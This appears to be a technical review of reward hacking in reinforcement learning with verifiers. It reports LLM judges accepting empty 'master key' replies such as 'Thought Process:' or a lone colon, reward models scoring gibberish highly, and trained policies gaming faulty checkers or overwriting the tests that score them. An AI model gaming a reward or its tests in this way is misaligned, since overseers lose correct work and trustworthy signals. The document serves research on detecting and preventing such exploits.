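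Tramèr and colleagues show that making a classifier less sensitive to harmless changes can make it ignore changes that matter. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters an input's true label. Simple measures of size don't match human judgement, so some harmless changes are larger than ε*. A classifier that resists only changes up to ε* may still react to those harmless changes, but one that resists larger changes must also ignore some that alter the label. They prove that constructing a distance measure that avoids this conflict is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

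They tested the tradeoff on images of handwritten digits. One model was mathematically proven to classify 87% of test images correctly under any perturbation up to a set size. The researchers altered images within that limit so that people would read a different digit. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images from an automated attack and 12% of those made by hand. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) likewise reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

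A verifier could face the same conflict. If the reference answer is "at least 5", the verifier should accept "5 or more" but reject "at most 5", which differs from the reference by only one word. Training it to ignore small changes in wording could make it accept "at most 5". The digit experiments establish the tradeoff for images, but they don't measure how often it affects text verifiers.

### Judges that accept empty answers

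*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that presentation alone can earn reward. The work began with a failed RLVR run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model surged despite a KL penalty in the objective.

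The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.3% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3.0% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The remaining responses they list were similar introductions without solutions. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses, so the proxy reward was high while the true reward was close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten such responses, which they call "master keys". Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were the two openers above, the word "Solution", and its equivalents in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The judges received the question, the reference answer and one of these responses. General-purpose judges were instructed to answer "NO" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

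None of the ten responses answers a question, so every acceptance is an error. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each judge accepted them, averaged over the ten responses. The last column shows the highest rate for any one response and dataset. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general subjects. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems and are listed in order of increasing difficulty.

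| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
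| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

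The last five rows are models fine-tuned for verification. Averages understate the risk, because a policy needs only one response that works. General-Verifier accepted a full stop on 1.3% of MATH questions but a blank space on 66.8%, and it accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME questions. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everything on the multi-subject questions but accepted more than a quarter of the empty responses on MATH and AIME.

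Judging normal responses well gave little protection against empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human labels on normal responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses.

Blocking the ten phrases would not solve the problem. The researchers searched about 1.5 million sentences and words for text similar to the English phrases and tried six of the results on GPT-4o. One of the six, "Let's do this step by step.", had a 50.0% acceptance rate on GSM8K.

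### Judge size and prompting

Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger judges did not consistently accept fewer empty responses. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but it agreed poorly with human labels, with a kappa of only 0.10. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, then rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The middle sizes offered the best balance of robustness and agreement with human labels.

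The researchers suggest that the smallest model relies on literal differences, the next sizes on rough similarity, and the middle sizes on a more careful comparison. They suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own answer instead of the policy's response. If so, an empty response would pass whenever the judge solved the problem correctly.

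Removing the question from the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since removing the question changes the task in other ways. On NaturalReasoning the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. For many open-ended questions, a judge needs the question to understand the answer.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the overall acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

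### The Master-RM repair

To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started with the 160,000 labelled examples used to train Multi-sub RM, the verifier from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical first sentence was a statement that the solver needed to find the mode, median and average. They labelled all 20,000 sentences "NO" and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data, producing Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B.

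The added examples target what Tramèr and colleagues call excessive invariance. Removing the rest of a solution removes its answer, and the label trains the judge to respond to that change. Although the training data included none of the ten test phrases, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted them only 0.1% of the time on average. Its ordinary judgement did not get worse. Its kappa with human labels was 0.90, and it was correct on 94.5% of cases in a public test of verifiers and 84.4% in a harder version.

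A comparison with general-purpose judges overstates how much the added fragments helped. Multi-sub RM used the same base model and the original 160,000 examples, and it already had an average acceptance rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B without verification training. The fragments mainly reduced the remaining acceptances, cutting the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The repair also covers a narrow class of responses, since it trains on openings and is tested on openings and punctuation. Zhao and colleagues leave other cues, such as phrases near the end of a solution that announce self-checking, to future work. They tested Master-RM on fixed responses rather than as the reward in a new training run, so their results don't show whether a policy would find another way to exploit it.

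### Later judges

Newer open models still accept the ten phrases. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) counted a question as a failure if any of the ten worked on it, which gives much higher figures than averaging over the ten. By this count, Qwen3-30B failed on 82.9% of MATH questions and 98.3% of GSM8K questions. The rates were 68.0% and 98.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, and 60.7% and 92.2% for Gemma-3-4B. The study did not cover proprietary models, so it does not show how the newest commercial judges behave.

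The researchers also searched for other short strings that each judge would accept, and found both fragments of chat formatting and ordinary words. The string "Okay," (including the comma) made Qwen3-30B accept 85% of the MATH questions on which it had rejected a wrong answer. A larger pool of strings, found with other models, fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset. The repair therefore generalised well beyond its training examples, but not completely.

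These tests replaced the whole response with the string. When Li and colleagues instead added the strings to the end of a wrong solution, the average acceptance rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges and zero for Master-RM, though Omni-Judge still accepted 58.1%. But a policy in training can drop the solution. In runs with Qwen3-30B as the judge, small policies found this exploit without any examples, and 88% of the wrong responses the judge accepted were empty.

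### Discriminative classifiers

Zhao and colleagues tested judges that write a verdict, whereas many classifiers output a score directly. Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds on mathematics. The two kinds work similarly when the verdict is one word, because the logit difference behind that word is a linear function of the judge's final hidden state (the list of numbers in its last layer), as in a simple discriminative classifier. Classifiers that output a score directly are therefore also at risk of shortcuts, although a phrase that fools one model may not fool another.

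The best evidence on direct scores comes from preference-trained reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied one that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. That reward model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. Using only the reward model's scores as feedback, they trained another model to produce meaningless text that averaged 43.8. All 800 test responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

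The reward model scored random strings at −3.4 on average, and none beat the GPT-5 answers. In a related attack on the same model, the first 1,792 tokens of the gibberish scored about 7, while the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. High scores therefore depended on particular patterns that the search had to find. The attack also scrambled the search model's output and imposed no KL penalty, so an ordinary policy would be much less likely to produce such text.

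Bukharin and colleagues searched only text that a language model would normally produce and still found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third favoured text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that between 79% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Swapping words for synonyms succeeded in fewer than 20% of cases. In the simulated setting, rewriting responses in styles such as Shakespearean English never made the reward model prefer a version that the stronger model ranked lower. The serious failures in these tests appeared only when a model was trained to find them.

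The attacks transferred poorly from one reward model to another, unlike the short phrases that fooled many of Zhao and colleagues' judges. A fixed list of known exploits would therefore be a poor test of a new classifier. Benchmark scores were little better as a test. After Bukharin and colleagues trained their own reward model for two rounds on examples from the search, their attack no longer succeeded against it, but its score on the original RewardBench had risen only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

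## How does training turn a rare error into a common one?

When a classifier returns only 0 or 1, an error it accepts earns the same reward as a correct answer. Equal rewards alone don't explain why errors would replace correct answers, because the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective keeps the relative probabilities that equally rewarded responses had in the reference model. But training moves towards higher reward in small steps, and those steps can favour one of two equally rewarded responses. Moya and colleagues worked out when they favour the errors.

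### Acceptance can rise while correctness falls

The analysis sorts responses into three groups: correct responses (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected responses (N). The probabilities that the policy's response falls into each group, averaged over prompts, are p_G, p_H and p_N. The acceptance rate, which is also the expected reward, is p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share of accepted responses is q = p_H / p. Responses in G and H receive the same reward. Training changes only how likely the policy is to sample from each group, not which responses belong to it.

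To follow the course of training, Moya and colleagues replace noisy updates with gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient g of the expected reward:

dθ/dt = g = ∇p

Acceptance then changes at the rate dp/dt = ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient, so it can never fall. Correctness has no such guarantee. Since p_G = p(1 − q), it changes at the rate

dp_G/dt = (1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt

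The first term is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses, and the second is the correctness lost as more of the accepted responses are errors. At p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, each additional percentage point of acceptance adds 0.5 points of correctness, and each additional point of hacked share removes 0.8 points. Correctness therefore falls if the hacked share rises by more than 0.625 points for each point of acceptance.

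Reward hacking here means that a later policy has higher acceptance but lower correctness than an earlier one. By Proposition 3.1, this happens under gradient flow if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment. Correctness can change only while the parameters are moving, and acceptance rises whenever they move, so every fall in correctness comes with a rise in acceptance.

### The simplest policy

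Suppose there is one prompt and one possible response in each group, and each response has its own logit. The policy turns the logits θ_G, θ_H and θ_N into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to its logit. Gradient flow then gives

dθ_G/dt = p_G(1 − p)

dθ_H/dt = p_H(1 − p)

The factor 1 − p is the advantage of an accepted response, which is its reward of 1 minus the average reward p. The correct response and the error have the same advantage, but the policy samples the more common response more often, so that response's logit rises faster.

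The log-odds of an error against a correct response are z = log(p_H / p_G), which here equals θ_H − θ_G. Subtracting one equation from the other and substituting p_H = pq and p_G = p(1 − q) gives

dz/dt = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. The table shows what these equations predict for two policies, one starting with a hacked share of 30% and the other with 70%. Both start with half of their responses accepted.

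| Acceptance | Hacked share (from 30%) | Correct (from 30%) | Hacked share (from 70%) | Correct (from 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 35% | 70% | 15% |
| 75% | 24% | 57% | 76% | 18% |
| 90% | 18% | 74% | 82% | 16% |
| 99% | 7% | 92% | 93% | 7% |

The policy that starts at 30% ends up almost always correct. For the policy that starts at 70%, the hacked share grows from the beginning, but correctness also improves until acceptance reaches about 75%. After that, correctness falls while the reward rises.

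The factor p(1 − p) makes the mixture change fastest when the verifier accepts about half of the responses. Learning stops when it accepts all of them, regardless of the mixture. For a single prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of this process but not its direction.

In this example, a rare error becomes rarer, but that outcome depends on there being only one correct response. Suppose instead that 30% of responses are correct, split evenly among 100 wordings, so that each wording has a probability of 0.3%. Suppose also that a single accepted error, such as an empty answer, has a probability of 2%. If every response has its own logit, the error's logit rises almost seven times as fast as that of any one correct wording, and the hacked share of accepted responses grows from about 6%. An error that always takes the same form can therefore overtake correct answers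 that are more common in total.

### The general condition

A neural network has no separate logit for each response. Its responses share parameters, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. To describe this, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of log p_G, log p_H and log p_N. Each is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of its group fastest. The reward gradient is a combination of them:

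g = p(1 − p) · [ (s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G) ]

Since z = log p_H − log p_G, its gradient is s_H − s_G, and its rate of change is the dot product of that direction with g:

dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

If all three groups have non-zero probability, the hacked share grows if and only if the expression in square brackets is positive (Proposition 3.2).

Moya and colleagues call the second term in the brackets hack bias. Accepted errors make up a fraction q of the accepted responses, so they contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to q. Hack bias is never negative, and if the three directions stay the same, it grows with q, so more errors lead to a stronger push towards errors.

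The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, compares the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones with the direction that favours errors over correct responses. If the two directions overlap, the leakage is positive, and learning to avoid rejected responses also shifts the policy from correct responses to errors. If they oppose each other, learning to answer correctly suppresses errors.

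The simplest policy provides a check. With the logits in the order G, H, N, the difference s_H − s_G is (−1, 1, 0) and s_G − s_N is (1, 0, −1). Their dot product is −1, and the squared length of the first is 2. The expression in brackets is therefore 2q − 1, as before. The leakage of −1 tends to make the error rarer, and the hack bias of 2q outweighs it only when q exceeds one half.

When q is close to zero, the hack bias almost disappears, so a very rare error can start becoming more common only if the leakage is positive or very slightly negative.

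### How shared features lower the threshold

Moya and colleagues tested the equations on contextual bandits, decision problems in which the policy receives a prompt, picks one response and gets a reward. They used eight prompts, each with 16 possible responses per group. Four numbers, called features, described each response, and the policy used the same four weights, one per feature, for all responses.

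The averages of two features differed between groups. The first feature averaged 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones. The second averaged +1 for accepted errors, −1 for correct responses and, in the main runs, −0.5 for rejected responses. We can think of the second feature as brevity, where accepted errors are very short, correct solutions are long and rejected attempts are fairly long.

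At the start of training, the accepted responses average q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on brevity. When q is above one quarter, this is higher than the rejected responses' average of −0.5, so shorter responses earn more reward and training raises the weight on brevity. Proposition 3.2 gives the same threshold, since the initial leakage is −1 and the initial hack bias is 4q.

Each run started with an acceptance rate of two thirds and a hacked share of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. When the share started at 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose. At 0.3, which is above the threshold but below one half, correctness rose at first and then fell as acceptance kept rising. At 0.5, correctness fell throughout. A small neural network with one hidden layer, which learned its own features, showed the same three patterns.

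Changing only the rejected responses also changed the outcome. With the initial hacked share fixed at 0.3, the researchers moved the rejected responses' average on the second feature to +0.5. The leakage became −3, the threshold rose to three quarters, and both acceptance and correctness improved throughout the run. When they moved the average to −1.5, the leakage became +1, and correctness rose briefly before declining. In the brevity example, the rejected attempts would now be even longer than the correct solutions, so shortening a response would help it avoid rejection, and very short errors would benefit most. With positive leakage, the hacked share initially grows from any starting value above zero.

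Counting a verifier's errors does not reveal this threshold. The three settings started with the same acceptance rate and hacked share, and differed only in responses that the verifier correctly rejected.

The bandits use exact gradients and features that the researchers chose, so they confirm the equations but don't show how often language models have positive leakage. The equations also describe only the current point in training. The directions s_G, s_H and s_N change as training continues, so a hacked share that is growing now may later shrink.

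### The digit task

Moya and colleagues then trained the language model Qwen2-0.5B with ordinary GRPO updates. Each prompt gave a table for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits. The model had to apply the table to six digits and write the resulting twelve. An answer was correct only if all twelve digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also included a hint, a twelve-digit answer with the right final pair and a mistake earlier. If the model copied the hint in the required format, the verifier accepted the wrong answer.

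Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on correct solutions, then added examples that copied the hint. The last stage of this training used 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with 16 responses in each, without a KL penalty.

The average acceptance rate on test prompts over five runs rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. With a different mixture of examples, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. These changes took only 320 sampled responses per GRPO run.

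The result shows that reward hacking can occur with sampled gradients and ordinary step sizes, which the theory does not cover. But the researchers designed the experiment in ways that made hacking more likely. They gave the model supervised examples of the error and included the error as a hint in every prompt. Copying the hint is also easier than applying the table six times. More than half of the accepted responses were already errors before GRPO began, so even the majority rule for the simplest policy would predict further growth. The runs show a common error becoming almost universal, but they don't test whether a rare one would spread.

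The verifier also accepted every correct answer, as the theory assumes. If a verifier rejected some correct answers, training would make those answers less likely, which could also lower total correctness. Proposition 3.2 would still describe the accepted responses if s_G referred only to the correct answers that the verifier accepts.

### Errors injected into an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, started with policies that had no special training in the error. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an exact checker for this task, they could inject errors into the reward and still measure the policy's true accuracy. Each run used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps with 256 responses per step. They set the difficulty so that both models initially solved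 about 20% of the problems.

Some of the injected errors were random. For example, the verifier might accept half of all wrong answers, whatever they contained. The policy cannot learn to trigger such errors, and correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. Other errors were systematic, meaning they depended on something in the response, such as a particular word. The table gives the trained policies' accuracy on 500 new problems. Every verifier in the table accepts all correct answers.

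| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of them, chosen at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those in responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those in responses containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did little harm, even though they affected half of all wrong answers, but the systematic errors did much more. When the verifier accepted answers close to the true value, its false positive rate (the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts) approached 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every response then earned the full reward, so the policy had little left to learn from and its accuracy stopped improving.

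The two trigger words had very different effects because the policies associated them with different behaviour. With "Certainly", a typical response began with the word and then worked through the sum as usual. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the Qwen policy solved 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% for the policy trained on exact rewards. With "python", the policies wrote code that was never run and then stated an arbitrary result. The Qwen policy solved only 4.0% of the problems, even with 16 attempts at each.

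The "python" result shows that when a language model's behaviors share parameters, rewarding one can change others. The verifier rewarded only the presence of a word, but the update raised the probability of everything that tended to come with it. In the notation of Moya and colleagues, the direction that made the word more likely also made correct calculation less likely.

Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a set tolerance on only one side of the true value. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than a verifier with the same tolerance on both sides, yet it produced worse policies, especially for OLMo. As in the bandits, the initial error rate poorly predicted the damage. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward steadily pushed the policy towards answers that were too high or too low.

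### Frequency and conditional advantage

To find out which triggers do the most damage, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 short phrases. For each phrase they measured two quantities in the untrained OLMo model. One was the phrase's frequency among sampled responses. The other was its conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would receive from an exact checker:

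C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

Here S_t is the set of sampled responses that contain the phrase t, and A*(y) is the advantage of response y under the true reward. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are correct more often than other responses to the same problems. The quantity doesn't measure the reward the faulty verifier gives for the phrase, because that verifier accepts every response containing it.

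The researchers then trained one policy for each phrase. Four examples show the range of outcomes.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt without answering. The phrase appeared often enough for training to reinforce it before the policy became good at the sums. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared less than half as often. The policy stopped using "Let me verify" as it learned to solve the sums, and its final reward was close to what an exact checker would have given.

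The phrases with positive conditional advantage spread even when they started out less common, because they appeared in good solutions. Learning to write "add the first two numbers" is part of learning to add. But once most responses contained the phrase, the verifier accepted them whether or not the sum was right, and progress stopped. As with positive leakage, learning to answer correctly also increased the behaviour that triggers the verifier's error.

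According to Gupta and Joshi, the drop in accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, but the four examples don't fit this well. The products for "let me verify" and "reason step by" are both negative and differ only by a factor of two, yet one policy was nearly unharmed and the other collapsed. Treating the two quantities as separate factors, as Egashira and colleagues do, works better.

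All of the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of responses. Even a phrase at 5% appears about 13 times in a batch of 256 responses, so these runs provide little evidence about errors that occur once in 1,000 responses or less often. The researchers ran each phrase only once, but they repeated the main experiments, such as those with "python" and "Certainly", with three random seeds and found the same outcomes each time. A larger model, OLMo3-32B, showed the same pattern of plateau and collapse.

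### Errors that the policy never finds

A response that never appears in the samples adds nothing to the policy gradient, so training cannot reinforce it directly, even if the verifier would give it a high score. Egashira and colleagues saw this with a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training. Its results with the faulty verifier resembled those with an exact one.

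Whether an error appears depends partly on the number of samples. If a policy produces it once in 100,000 responses, a run of 320 responses, as in the digit task, has about a 0.3% chance of including it. A run of 128,000 responses, as in the arithmetic experiments, has about a 72% chance. Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the policy's distribution, also makes unusual responses more likely. More exploration can lead to better solutions, but it also makes the policy more likely to produce responses that the verifier scores incorrectly.

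Training reinforces an accepted error most strongly on problems that the policy cannot yet solve. In a GRPO group of eight, an accepted error gets an advantage of about +2.65 if the other seven responses are all rejected, but only +0.38 if six of them are correct and one is rejected. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in a study of policies that could modify their own evaluator. The policies backed off after their early attempts to hack it failed, but they later tried again and succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

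An error can also become more likely before the policy has sampled it, because updates from similar responses change its probability. For example, if shorter responses earn more reward, training may gradually make an empty response more likely, until the policy samples one and it earns reward too.

Egashira and colleagues showed how quickly this process can teach a policy an unusual way to earn reward. They built a verifier that rejected every answer it classified as English, even when the answer was correct. At the start of training, it rejected almost every correct response. The few it accepted earned reward, and training made such responses common. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both policies then improved at arithmetic.

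Some triggers are hard to exploit even when the policy produces them. Egashira and colleagues tried verifiers that accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range. In most runs the false positive rate stayed below 30%, perhaps because the policy could not control its length precisely. The range near 300 tokens, the typical length of responses after training with an exact checker, was easier to exploit. How reliably a trigger worked also mattered. When "python" triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, training was slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word, and its results were close to those with an exact checker.

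A more capable policy may find errors that a weaker one cannot produce. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model could already get close to the right answer on many sums, and its accuracy declined during training when the verifier accepted answers that were slightly off. Its accuracy levelled off only when the tolerance was as small as 0.01%, whereas the accuracy of the Qwen3 and OLMo base models levelled off even at 10%. Capability can also protect a policy, because a policy that already solves most problems produces more correct responses for training to reinforce.

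Earlier training can teach a policy an error that it would rarely have found by itself. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which policies could overwrite the tests that scored them. Six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all. Of eight models trained without such examples, two also learned to hack, but their true reward levelled off instead of collapsing. With so few models, the study is better evidence that learned errors can become common quickly than that 1.2% is generally enough to cause hacking.

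Errors that occur naturally may lack a simple trigger. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied existing test suites for programming problems. Gaps in these suites let some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems, and that the share of wrong programs among those the tests accepted did not grow over 800 steps. A gap in one problem's tests may be useless on the next problem, whereas "python" worked on every sum.

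LLM judges can have flaws that a policy can exploit on many problems, such as accepting a response that contains only an opening phrase. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tried to predict before training which of a real judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. The rate at which the starting policy triggered each flaw was a better predictor than the judge's accuracy or false positive rate alone.

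## How do the form of the score and the strength of optimisation change the outcome?

The faulty verifiers in the arithmetic experiments gave every accepted response the same reward, so the policy gained nothing by raising an accepted response's score further. Many classifiers return a graded score, which can also reward increases beyond the point of acceptance. The outcome then depends on the form of the score and on how much the trainer lets the policy change to raise it.

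### Logit, probability or yes/no

The trainer can reward the policy with a discriminative classifier's logit z, its probability σ(z), or a yes/no verdict with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows how much reward the policy gains in each case by raising the logit.

| Change in the logit | Logit reward | Probability reward | Yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.46 | 1 |
| From 3 to 6 | 3 | 0.045 | 0 |
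| From 6 to 15 | 9 | 0.002 | 0 |

A logit reward has no upper limit, so if the classifier gives higher scores to responses with confident closing sentences, a policy that already answers every question correctly can keep increasing its reward by adding them. A probability reward levels off, because its slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) falls from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to about 0.0025 at a logit of 6. A yes/no reward stops increasing once the classifier accepts the response.

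The yes/no reward is overly sensitive at the threshold. Raising the logit from −0.01 to 0.01 increases it by 1, while a reward equal to the probability would increase by only 0.005. The yes/no reward also discards information about the classifier's confidence. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, an answer that scores 0.99 is more likely to be right than one that scores 0.51, but both earn 1.

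Preference-trained reward models need an extra step, because their scores have no natural zero. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the sigmoid function:

r_shaped(x, y) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid of the difference between the scores of the policy's response and a reference response is the probability that a judge would prefer the policy's response. Using this probability as the reward, and averaging it over several reference responses, makes the reward more stable than using a single reference. A response that scores 5 points above its reference receives a reward of 0.993, and one that scores 10 points above receives 0.99995, so the policy gains little by raising its score further.

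Neither the sigmoid nor the threshold corrects a wrong ranking. If a wrong answer has a higher logit than a correct one, it also has a higher probability, and a yes/no reward can at best give the two the same score.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

A score that levels off protects the policy only if small differences in reward cause small updates. GRPO removes this protection by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantages a root mean square of 1 unless all the scores in the group are equal. Suppose a classifier gives four responses scores of 0.981, 0.983, 0.979 and 0.985. The mean is 0.982 and the standard deviation is about 0.0022, so the advantages are about −0.45, 0.45, −1.34 and 1.34. Scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 would produce exactly the same advantages. The differences of a few thousandths may reflect only wording, but they cause a full-sized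 update.

The division therefore undoes much of the benefit of using a probability. If four accepted responses have logits of 3, 4, 5 and 6, the logit reward gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The probability reward gives −1.64, 0.04, 0.68 and 0.92. The gaps between the top three responses are smaller, but the policy is still clearly rewarded for raising the logit from 4 to 6.

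Dividing by the group's standard deviation does, however, limit the advantage that one extreme score can produce. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65, even if one response has a logit of a million. The same limit applies to penalties. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that as one response's reward falls without bound, its normalised advantage approaches a fixed negative value, while the others all approach the same small positive value. In a group of eight, a huge penalty for one detected error would give the other seven responses about +0.38 each, including any with undetected errors.

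*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generators, calls this magnification an "illusory advantage". Its reward models gave similar images almost identical scores, and normalisation turned the gaps into large advantages, which led to reward hacking. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds the same effect in language-model agents when every attempt in a group fails and only a small bonus separates the scores, as with the search agents' retrieval bonus. Neither study measures the harm to text verifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for any graded score.

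Only groups with nearly equal scores have this problem. If four of eight responses score about 0.98 and the other four about 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.48. Two accepted responses whose scores differ by 0.006 then have advantages that differ by only about 0.01. But nearly equal scores become more common as the policy improves, because more groups consist entirely of accepted responses.

The simplest repair is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) does this in a variant called Dr. GRPO, which also removes GRPO's division by response length. The four advantages in the example become −0.001, 0.001, −0.003 and 0.003, about 450 times smaller than before. Dr. GRPO was designed to fix a different problem, a bias in GRPO that made responses longer, especially wrong ones. According to *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), *The Dark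 Room in the Reward Channel* found that removing the division by the standard deviation could also prevent the collapse of its agents.

The choice of algorithm may matter less with yes/no rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for only 80 steps, which is a short test. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% accuracy in one run and 54.4% in another, compared with 52.6% for the standard algorithm, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

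Yes/no rewards can fail in the opposite way, by producing groups with identical scores, which teach the policy nothing. *PAPO* (2026) describes a run in which the share of such groups grew. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that the three algorithms differ in how they treat the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO, the GRPO variant in the arithmetic experiments, discards groups where it is zero, which are those with identical scores.

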